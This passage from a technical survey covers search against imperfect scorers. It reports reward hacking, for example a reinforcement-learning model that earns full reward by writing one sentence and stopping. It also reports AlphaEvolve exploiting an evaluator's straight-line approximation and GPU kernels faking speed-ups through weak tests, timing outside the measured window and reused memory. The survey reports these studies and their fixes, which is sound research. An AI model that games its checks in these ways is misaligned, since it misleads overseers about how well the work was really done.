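The average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 for a larger Skywork model with 7 billion weights, and it fell from 0.66 to 0.44 for a Qwen model of the same size. Each average covers only eight solutions, and the Qwen model's starting average on the other set of eight was 0.29, so small differences mean little. The volume measure is also hard to interpret because it was largest for the Qwen model, on which the search failed.

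The Qwen reward model resisted one kind of search but not another. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model by reinforcement learning with the Qwen model's score as the reward, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The language model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence scored well because the reward model checks for errors and the sentence contains no mathematical error. Each search method has its own landscape, as each mutation operator does, so a reward model on which one method gets stuck can be easy for another to climb.

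With the small Skywork model as the reward, the score rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained model's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average reward from 0.64 to 0.47. The average had been 0.25 before training, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. Given the low accuracy, the rest didn't reflect correct reasoning either. But AIME problems are very hard for a language model with 1.5 billion weights, so few real improvements were available in this search.

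### Proteins designed on a learned landscape

Biologists can check a learned score by making proteins that score highly and testing them. *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2024) reports such a test on GB1, the small binding protein discussed earlier. The researchers trained several kinds of model on variants with one or two mutations. They then used simulated annealing to climb each model's predicted fitness, producing designs with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations out of 56 positions. They made nearly 2,000 designs and tested them on the surface of yeast cells.

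Most designs with 5 or 10 mutations worked, but success fell sharply beyond that. For the two simplest kinds of model, nearly all designs with 5 or 10 mutations bound their target better than the natural protein. The researchers examined 20 designs more closely. The five with 5 to 10 mutations all bound better than the natural protein, while the five with 20 mutations bound less well. The learned score was therefore still useful at up to five times as many mutations as its training data covered, but not at ten times as many.

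Designs with many mutations failed in two ways. Those from the simplest models probably no longer folded. Many from convolutional networks, which detect patterns along the whole protein, seemed to fold properly even with 40 or 50 mutations, but they didn't bind. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that these networks learned general rules of folding but gave too little weight to the binding surface.

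The researchers also trained 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' predictions were very similar for up to two mutations but diverged farther from the data, reaching implausibly extreme values. Designs based on the median or 5th percentile of the 100 networks' predictions worked about as well as those from the simplest models and better than those from single convolutional networks.

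Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to which model to climb. A network that used the protein's structure was the best at picking out the fittest of 121,174 variants with four mutations, but it did worse than the simplest models at designing proteins with 5, 10 or 20 mutations. In a fixed test, a model ranks variants that someone else chose, whereas a search finds the variants that the model overrates most. The same difference may explain how a reward model can top a benchmark and still give its highest scores to gibberish.

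Even the successful designs improved something slightly different from what the researchers had expected. They gave a stronger binding signal in yeast, but the designs that the researchers measured in detail did not differ significantly from the natural protein in how strongly they bound at equilibrium. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the original training data partly reflected how slowly the proteins detached from their target.

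How far a climb can go depends on the protein and the model. In an earlier test on GB1, *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* reports that a design with 10 mutations was soluble but more distant designs were not. *Machine Learning*, a commentary in *eLife*, describes an experiment in which a neural network was more successful at designing working variants of one fluorescent protein than of two related ones.

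### When quality rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2023 how quality changes as a search climbs a reward model's score. In their synthetic set-up, one reward model, the gold model, stands in for human judgement and labels the data used to train other reward models, called proxies. The search uses only the proxies' scores. As the search continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold model is itself learned, so this method can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with the proxies.

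The same pattern appears in more recent experiments that measure quality by whether answers are correct. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per grade-school math problem from a small Llama model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy reached 79.3% with a moderate number of answers and fell to 71.5% with 512. The answers were sampled independently, so selecting from too many candidates can lower accuracy even when the search takes no steps.

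A made-up example shows how a few false peaks can produce the whole curve. Suppose a reward model scores nearly all answers perfectly, and their quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But one answer in 1,000 scores 10 and has a quality of −5. If we draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score, the averages are:

| Answers drawn | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
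|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen answer | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Quality of the chosen answer | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −2.0 |

At first, extra draws mostly find better ordinary answers, but later they mostly raise the chance of drawing a false one. Making false answers ten times rarer would delay the fall but not prevent it.

The false answers here come from the same language model as all the others, so the search doesn't have to travel far to find them. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out more generally that a search may move a long way in a direction where the score stays accurate, or find a serious error right next to its starting point. The kind of error also matters. Adding 10 to every score does no harm, for example, because the answers stay in the same order. Wahi also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality could rise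 steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the answers the search favours.

Wahi reports that, in a deployed system, one change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change.

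### Three remedies

#### Bounded rewards

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of transforming the reward before training a language model on it. The method it proposes replaces the score r with 1/(1 + e^−(r − r₀)), where r₀ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the predicted chance that people would prefer the new answer to the reference.

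This changes which updates look worthwhile. Suppose eleven answers start level with their references, and an update raises one to 26 points above its reference and lowers the other ten to 2 points below theirs. The raw scores add up to a gain of 6. After the transformation, the first answer gains 0.5 and the others lose 0.38 each, for a net loss of 3.3, so the large gain on one answer no longer outweighs the small losses on the other ten.

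Fu and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a language model with 2 billion weights. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with those from before the training. After one pass through the data, the trained model won 70.8% of comparisons when trained on the transformed reward and 0.1% when trained on the raw one.

Limiting the reward was not enough by itself. When Fu and colleagues clipped scores to within one standard deviation of their running average, the win rate was 0%, possibly because this window moves up as the average rises, so there is always more to gain. Their own method helped less with GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt with each other, than with PPO. They think much of the method's benefit comes from stabilizing the second network that PPO uses to predict future rewards.

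The transformation also preserves the order of any two answers to the same prompt. A hill climber that improves a single answer would therefore take the same steps as before, and a search that draws many answers and keeps the best would keep the same one. Either could still end on the same gibberish.

#### Pessimism

Pessimism lowers the score of answers that the reward model is unlikely to judge well. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. When this network makes a large error, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws and at 512 draws:

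| Questions | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall on GSM8K, though accuracy still ended slightly below its peak. The last column suggests that most of the benefit came from choosing typical answers, regardless of their reward model scores. On the other two sets of questions, ignoring the reward model worked best. A search that always prefers typical answers will also miss an answer that is unusual because it is better. The strength of the penalty also needs tuning. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, a weak penalty raised the accuracy at 512 draws only from 71.2% to 72.5%.

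Disagreement between reward models is another sign of uncertainty. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. Among ordinary answers, the models' disagreement barely correlated with quality as judged by a gold model (−0.05). Among answers from a search for false peaks, the correlation was −0.70. So a penalty for disagreement is mostly noise near the start of a climb and becomes informative far from it.

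#### Adversarial training

Bukharin and colleagues also used such answers as training data. They searched for answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low, added about 1,000 of them to the data as examples of bad answers, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the same kind of search no longer succeeded.

Language models trained on the new reward model improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined, but in the synthetic set-up their best quality was only slightly higher than before. The whole process took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips instead of 224. On RewardBench, the new reward model scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%. This small difference is another sign that a fixed test is a poor guide to how a score holds up under search.

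Adding more than about 1,000 of these examples made the results worse, probably because the examples were too similar. The method also relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any bad answer that both score highly. A reward model that withstands this search may still fail under a different one, as the Qwen model did.

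## Selecting partial solutions step by step with an imperfect verifier

A search can also use a learned score before an answer is complete. In step-level beam search, a language model writes several possible first steps of a solution, and a verifier (here, a learned model) scores each one. The search keeps the few with the highest scores, extends each with several possible next steps, scores these, and repeats until the solutions are complete. The number it keeps each round is called the width. With a width of two and eight candidates per round, the language model writes four possible next steps for each partial solution kept.

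Some verifiers are process reward models, like those in the previous section. Others are value models, which estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer from the current partial solution. The usual alternative to beam search is to sample complete solutions independently, which is called best-of-N when the verifier selects one of them.

### Losing every workable start

A partial solution is workable if some continuation leads to a correct answer. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle whose goal is to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. A search has three candidates for the first step. Adding 4 and 8 leaves 7, 8 and 12, dividing 8 by 4 leaves 2, 7 and 8, and dividing 8 by 8 leaves 1, 4 and 7. Suppose a verifier scores them 82, 80 and 76. Only the last is workable, since (7 − 1) × 4 = 24, but a search with a width of two discards it because it keeps only the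 two highest-scoring candidates.

Beam search extends the partial solutions it keeps and can't return to those it has discarded. If verifier errors lead it to discard every partial solution that could be completed correctly, the search can't succeed. When a verifier wrongly rejects a correct complete solution, that solution still exists, and a vote or a second verifier may pick it out.

Small risks at each step add up quickly over a long solution. If a search has a 5% chance of losing its last workable partial solution at each of 20 steps, the probability that it still has one at the end is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To raise that probability to 90%, the risk would have to fall to about 0.5% per step.

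A stepwise search with a 36% chance of success can still be much better than sampling complete solutions. Suppose each step a language model writes has an 80% chance of keeping the solution workable. A complete 20-step solution is then correct 1.2% of the time. A search that tries eight candidates at each step and keeps one takes about as much computation as sampling eight complete solutions, which have a 9% chance of including a correct one.

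With a larger budget, the comparison depends on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. Five searches use about the same budget as 40 samples. If the verifier's errors are independent across searches, at least one search succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 37% for the samples. If the verifier makes the same mistakes on the same problems every time, five searches still succeed only 36% of the time, about as often as 40 samples. Sampling reaches 95% with 256 samples.

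### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that sampling does catch up in practice. They tested two small language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

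On GSM8K, a search guided by a process reward model was over 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary sampling when each produced one solution. With 16 solutions each, the search was behind repeated sampling, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook a search guided by a value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

These comparisons count finished solutions, but the search generated eight candidate steps for each step it kept. Some of its early lead therefore came from extra computation, and it later fell behind despite generating far more text.

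The search did worst on the hardest problems, where it should have been most useful. The table shows its lead in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath guided by a value model. The last column gives the lead when the training data left out the hardest level.

| Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
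| 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |

Yu and colleagues (2025) traced most of the failures to selection. They completed each partial solution several times to see whether any completion gave the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the value model, the language model had produced workable partial solutions, but at some step the search discarded all of them.

Choosing survivors partly at random, with higher-scoring starts more likely to be drawn, raised the share of selection steps that kept a workable start by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On the hardest untrained problems, the gain was largest at the highest temperature the researchers tried. Value-model scores are estimated probabilities, so at that temperature the highest-scoring start was at most about 1.1 times as likely to survive as the lowest-scoring one. On these problems, an almost random choice of eight starts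 out of 64 therefore kept a workable start more often than the verifier's top eight did. One possible reason is that the top eight resemble each other, so a single misjudgement can fill all eight places with unworkable starts.

*Rollout Roulette* (2025) bases its search method, particle filtering, on random selection of this kind. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that particle filtering can still settle too early when the scores are overconfident, and that preserving variety and looking ahead improves results.

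### Why the luckiest error wins

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analysed this failure mathematically. They assume that

score = true value + bias + noise,

where the bias has a fixed limit and the noise is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for every candidate in a round. The noise is independent from one candidate to the next. Both the limit on the bias and the size of the noise may shrink, but not grow, as a solution gets longer.

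Suppose a round has w workable starts and h hopeless ones, and the search keeps only the top scorer. Let g be the largest lead that any workable start has over any hopeless one before noise, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Their theorem states that, for any number a,

P(the search keeps a hopeless start) ≥ Φ(a)^w × [1 − Φ(a + g)^h],

where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a. The first factor is the chance that no workable start has noise above a. The second is the chance that at least one hopeless start has noise above a + g, which is enough to overcome even the largest lead. As h grows, it becomes more likely that some hopeless start is this lucky, even though the verifier is no less accurate on any single candidate.

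The bound is cautious. With one workable start, seven hopeless ones and a lead of two standard deviations, it gives a risk of at least 12%. If the workable start leads all seven by the same amount, the exact risk is 29%. The table gives exact risks for this simple case:

| Lead, in standard deviations of the noise | Risk per step, 7 hopeless starts | Risk per step, 63 hopeless starts | Survival over 20 steps, 7 hopeless starts |
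|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8% | 27% | 18% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 6.6% | 76% |

With a lead of two standard deviations, a verifier ranks one pair of starts correctly 92% of the time, but it is therefore almost useless for 20 selections in a row under these conditions. A better language model helps a lot. If four of the eight starts are workable, the risk of discarding every workable start in one selection falls from 29% to 2% at the same lead. A wider beam helps less. With one workable start among eight, keeping two starts instead of one lowers the risk to 13%, because two hopeless starts must both outscore the workable one.

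### Errors that several starts share

Scoring each partial solution many times and averaging the scores reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged. Qian and colleagues tested this on routes through 50 cities, averaging 16 scores for each possible next move. At the decision points they classed as conflicts, keeping the top four moves discarded the best one 64.4% of the time, and keeping the top six discarded it 39.1% of the time. These points are probably harder than average, so the figures don't apply to a whole search.

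They also proved how large a difference must be for a search to delete a start safely. If bias can shift any score by up to L, two equally good starts can appear 2L apart, so the search should delete a start only if its score trails by more than 2L. Bias can also hide up to 2L of a real difference, so only a real difference above 4L is certain to produce a large enough gap in the scores. Averaging more scores doesn't change these thresholds. If L is 5 points, the 6-point gap in the puzzle of 24 is below the 10-point threshold for deletion.

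In practice, Qian and colleagues set a threshold instead of estimating L. They run the original search on other tasks with known outcomes, record how far workable starts score below the top-scoring start, and base the threshold on those gaps. A new search then deletes only starts whose gap exceeds the threshold.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy for shared errors is to keep starts that differ from each other. Their rule chooses the set with the highest value of

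total score − B × √(sum of similarities),

where the sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each start with itself, and similarities range from 0 to 1. They show that if similar starts have similar errors, the penalty is the largest total error the set can have, with B setting the scale. The rule thus picks the set with the best worst case.

For example, suppose B is 1 and the search keeps two starts. Two nearly identical starts that score 0.90 and 0.89 have a penalty of about 2, for a total of −0.21. Replacing the second with an unrelated start that scores 0.70 lowers the penalty to 1.41 and raises the total to 0.19, so the rule selects the more varied pair.

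Joo and Klabjan report that this rule improved on ordinary beam search by 17% to 35% on average. They tested two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a process reward model of 1.5 billion weights. The percentages are relative, and much of the gain comes from AIME contests with 30 problems each, where going from 8.9% to 16.7% correct counts as an 88% improvement. Averaging the relative gains in their main results table gives only 3% to 28%, depending on the model and budget. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the rule added 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. It beat best-of-N in all four comparisons on those problems, whereas ordinary beam search lost three.

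### Going back a step

Another remedy is to let the search undo its choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces a random walk called VGB that can add a step or erase the last one. It adds a given step with probability proportional to the language model's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the result. It erases the last step with probability proportional to the verifier's score for the current partial solution. It stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires.

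Erasing steps cancels much of the effect of a wrong score. If the verifier overrates a partial solution, the walk enters it too often, but the same inflated score makes the walk more likely to step back out. In the long run, how often the walk visits a complete solution depends only on the language model's probability for that solution and the verifier's final score for it. Backtracking also makes a verifier useful when its score drops one step after a mistake, which is too late for a search that only moves forward.

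Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the walk samples complete solutions of any length in almost the right proportions if every intermediate score is within a constant factor of the true value and the final scores are exact. For solutions of H steps, the basic version takes on the order of H³ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a refinement reduces this to H². For 20 steps, that is roughly 8,000 or 400 moves, compared with 20 selections for a search that only moves forward.

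The VGB experiments were small and included sequences of brackets and test cases for short Python functions, written by a language model with half a billion weights. VGB usually matched the desired mix of outputs better than methods without backtracking, but in most cases it needed more computation. The experiments did not include long mathematical solutions.

### When early selection still wins

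Stepwise selection helps when workable and hopeless partial solutions differ in score by much more than the verifier's errors. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the verifier. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) ran beam search with three language models. When the score was the model's own probability for the text, a beam width of four left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 points. The same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points when a process reward model provided the scores.

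More capable language models still need a good way to score partial solutions. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested models as large as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, and found that accuracy stayed flat or fell as beams widened. These searches ranked partial solutions by the model's own probability, so the result is little evidence about how good verifiers would perform. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, showed the risk of ranking this way. A search of width one can lose the best answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws, unless the right partial solution is always more probable than its rivals by some fixed margin.

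The next table compares selection at the end with stepwise selection, using the same verifier for both. The figures are the average percentage of math problems answered correctly. The first two rows come from *GPRM* (2026), the third from *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), and the last two from *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

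| Language model | Verifier | Selection at the end | Stepwise selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | R-PRM-7B | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPRM-4B | 50.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.7 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepSeek-VM-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.7 |

Stepwise selection clearly helped with only two of the four verifiers. Some of the gain with GPRM may come from extra computation, since the stepwise search processed about 60% more text. Cinquin and colleagues found that their verifier was least reliable early in a solution. Its scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier.

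Wang and colleagues trained their value model on 2.5 million partial solutions. Their search also selects infrequently and weakly, scoring blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of single steps and discarding half of the candidates each time. It then takes a weighted vote at the end. With a larger language model of 14 billion weights, it scored 61.0%, slightly above the 59.6% for a simple majority vote.

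Before running a long search, a developer can estimate the risk by completing each start in a sample several times, as Yu and colleagues did, and counting how often the verifier's top choices include no workable start. A 20-step search can tolerate a risk of 0.5% per selection. By the 3/m rule from the section on stalls, confirming that the risk is that low takes about 600 selections without a loss. A search with five selections can tolerate a risk of 2%, which takes about 150 to confirm.

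## Climbing the score of a program evaluator

When the candidates are programs, a program evaluator can often score them by running each one and checking its output. The evaluator isn't learned, so it avoids many of the errors of reward models. But its designers decide what it checks and how much each result adds to the score, and those decisions determine whether the fitness landscape has slopes, plateaus or cliffs.

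### One task scored in two ways

Suppose a program has to place six coins around a seventh of the same size, so that all six touch it and none overlap. The coins must be exactly 60° apart, so only one pattern works, apart from rotations. The program stores six angles in multiples of 10°, and each edit moves one coin by 10°, so every arrangement has 12 neighbours. The search starts with coins at 0°, 50°, 100°, 150°, 200° and 250°, so five pairs overlap.

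A pass-or-fail evaluator gives 1 point for a correct arrangement and 0 for any other. Only about one arrangement in 504,000 is correct, and the rest form a single plateau. A climber that accepts ties needs around half a million evaluations to find a correct one, about as many as random guessing. Moving any coin in a correct arrangement by 10° drops the score from 1 to 0.

A graded evaluator could instead subtract the depth of each overlap, measured in coin radii. The start then scores −1.55, and widening a 50° gap to 60° adds 0.31. The shortest route to the solution takes nine moves. Five raise the score and four leave it unchanged. A climber that accepts ties needs roughly a hundred evaluations, while one that rejects them gets stuck at −0.93 after two moves.

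Suppose the graded evaluator never checks that there are six coins, and an edit can also delete a coin. Deleting the coin at 50° removes two overlaps and adds 0.62 to the score, twice as much as any single shift. Deleting the coins at 150° and 250° as well brings the score to its maximum of 0, but the result is worthless because three coins are missing. This route is shorter and steeper than the one that keeps all six coins, so a steepest climber would take it.

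Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, faced similar choices when they applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. For the 11-dimensional version of the coin task, they used an overlap penalty like the one above, and AlphaEvolve placed 593 spheres around a central sphere, one more than the previous record. Another problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs would have been a valid way to score attempts, but using the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful.

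Noisy measurements can also create false gains. Suppose an evaluator scores programs by their speed, with a random error of 2% in each timing, and a search tries 1,000 programs that are all equally fast. The luckiest will appear about 6.5% faster than average. The search will keep that program as its best, and will usually reject a later one that really is 3% faster.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran into this problem when searching for programs that answer competition mathematics questions through several calls to a small language model. The selected programs' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions, compared with about 5% for a majority vote. They addressed this by testing every program cheaply and retesting only the best fifth more thoroughly. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every program thoroughly,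 and it found a program that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Where the search budget goes

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoTrace, a collection of 121 runs of four systems that use language models to evolve programs. The runs covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, and each lasted 100 rounds.

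The best program was a median of six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. A typical run produced about 100 programs, so more than 90% of them were not ancestors of the best program. Some of this is unavoidable, since any search has to try many changes that fail. But the median run on the contest problems made no gains after about the halfway point.

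The searches also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code added matched lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, often only five rounds before. In one run, edits changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored it a few rounds later, and then removed and restored it again. The repeated share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, perhaps partly because there were more deleted lines to match. An appendix suggests that the 30% includes lines that differ only in their numbers, comments or spacing, so exact restorations may be rarer. Still, the pattern resembles the chains of edits in an earlier section that kept returning to the same few programs.

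#### How much tuning alone can recover

Changes to constants were the most common kind of edit. To test how much these changes can achieve alone, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs. A language model picked out the adjustable constants in each program, typically six, and a standard optimiser tuned them without changing the rest of the code. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs with only 24 evaluations each.

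Tuning matched or beat the best score of the whole run for 13 of the 15 programs where the two were compared. In one run, 100 rounds of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program produced a score of 0.886.

This is a small sample, but it suggests that mathematical tasks could be done more efficiently if the language model looked for new algorithms and an ordinary optimiser set the constants. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer than changes to constants but more likely to raise the score. Tuning may also make selection fairer. If a new algorithm scores 0.6 with poor constants and could reach 0.9 with good ones, a search that compares untuned programs will discard it in favour of an old algorithm that has already reached its limit of 0.7.

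The benefit of tuning depends on the task. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports a test on nine GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Trying 12 settings for how each kernel divides up its data made the set only 1.2% faster overall, because the language model's default settings were already close to the best.

### Selection compared with plain sampling

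If lines of descent are so short, a search without them might do as well. In a workshop abstract, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues tested this on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. They sampled programs independently from a language model and kept the best one. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on eight of the problems and matched AlphaEvolve on two.

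The full paper from 2026 gives a more cautious result. With a budget of $20 per problem for each method, plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on only four of the nine problems. A second method did so on six. It generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran successfully into the prompt, and generates another batch. The table shows five of the problems, and higher is better in every row:

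| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sampling with earlier programs | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
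| Spheres around a central one, 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the small differences may be luck. But the method that beat it most often never selects parents by score. That method's advantage over plain sampling must come from building on earlier programs, whether or not they were the best.

Sampling does so well partly because many of the sampled programs are themselves search algorithms. Georgiev and colleagues usually asked AlphaEvolve for programs that search for a good construction within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, in which a single program may try millions of candidates. Much of the hill climbing happens inside these programs, so plain sampling benefits from it too.

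Evolution may matter more on harder problems. AlphaEvolve is far ahead of everything else in the last row of the table, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap doesn't show what selection contributed. In a separate test on ten machine-learning competitions, plain sampling matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system on only two, while sampling with earlier programs did so on six. Building on earlier work therefore seems to matter more in these competitions.

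Gideoni and colleagues also cite a later test by Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proofs of open mathematical theorems and found that a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve. This supports the view that a more elaborate system adds little, even with larger budgets. But the simple system still evolved its programs, so the test doesn't show that independent sampling would have been enough.

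How people set up the problem mattered more than which search method they used. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the evaluator accepted a wider class of functions and the search was easier. Every method they tried then reached 0.3482 with the same budget, an improvement about 20 times as large.

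### Loopholes and their repairs

A search can also exploit a mistake in the evaluator. One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find how few triangles a large network can contain at each density of links. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area earning a better score. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and scored better than the best possible answer.

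Georgiev and colleagues noticed the mistake because they already knew the true curve. They replaced the straight lines with an estimate based on how steeply the curve can rise, which may overestimate the area but never underestimate it. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct answer. A known limit on the score makes such mistakes easy to detect, unless the loophole gives only a modest gain.

In another problem, AlphaEvolve proposed highly irregular functions that exploited the evaluator's approximate integration. Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to functions made of flat steps of fixed width, as they did in related problems, because the integrals of such functions can be calculated exactly. In the cylinder problem, they required every contact to lie within a fixed cube to guard against numerical errors from nearly parallel cylinders.

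Exact checks can be slow, so for some problems they compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. A search could use the fast one for most candidates and the exact one for any new record. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, lists designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics as one of the tasks that remain for mathematicians.

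#### Fast programs that skip the work

Benchmarks for GPU kernels have had many more loopholes. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks, compares each kernel's output with that of the standard PyTorch library and times both. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran an evolutionary search on 200 of these tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had reached false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Their repaired benchmark tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states, and measures its running time in more than one way.

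Some loopholes come from test inputs that are too much alike. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a kernel for ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. All the test inputs were positive or zero, so the kernel returned them unchanged and scored a 374-fold speed-up. The researchers added tests with negative, larger and much smaller inputs. They also let PyTorch use a faster mode that the original comparison had left off. The best model's average speed-up then fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of that drop came from the fairer comparison, since the new inputs affected only 11.6% of problems.

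Other flaws are in how the evaluator compares outputs. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* notes that KernelBench accepts errors of up to 0.0001, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes whenever all the correct values are smaller than that. *Kevin* (2025) describes an evaluator that ran PyTorch first and then gave the tested kernel the same memory for its output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could still pass, because PyTorch's results remained in the rest of the memory. Running the tested kernel first fixed this.

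A kernel can also do its work outside the timed period. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes kernels that move the computation to a separate queue on the chip, so the timer stops before the work is done but the answer is ready in time for the correctness check. It addresses this by measuring speed and accuracy in separate processes that the kernel can't reach, under conditions close to real use. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports kernels that reused stored results across repeated timing runs. It counters them with random inputs, copies of the input data, and a cleared cache before each timing.

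Zhang and colleagues found the ReLU loophole in independently sampled kernels, without evolutionary search. A longer search is more likely to find a rare loophole, just as drawing more answers in the reward-model example made a false one more likely to win.

### Exact evaluators, learned scores and held-out tests

An exact evaluator can measure the wrong thing, but its mistakes are usually easier to fix than a reward model's, because a reward model has no single line of code to correct. For example, running the tested kernel before PyTorch blocks that memory trick for every future kernel.

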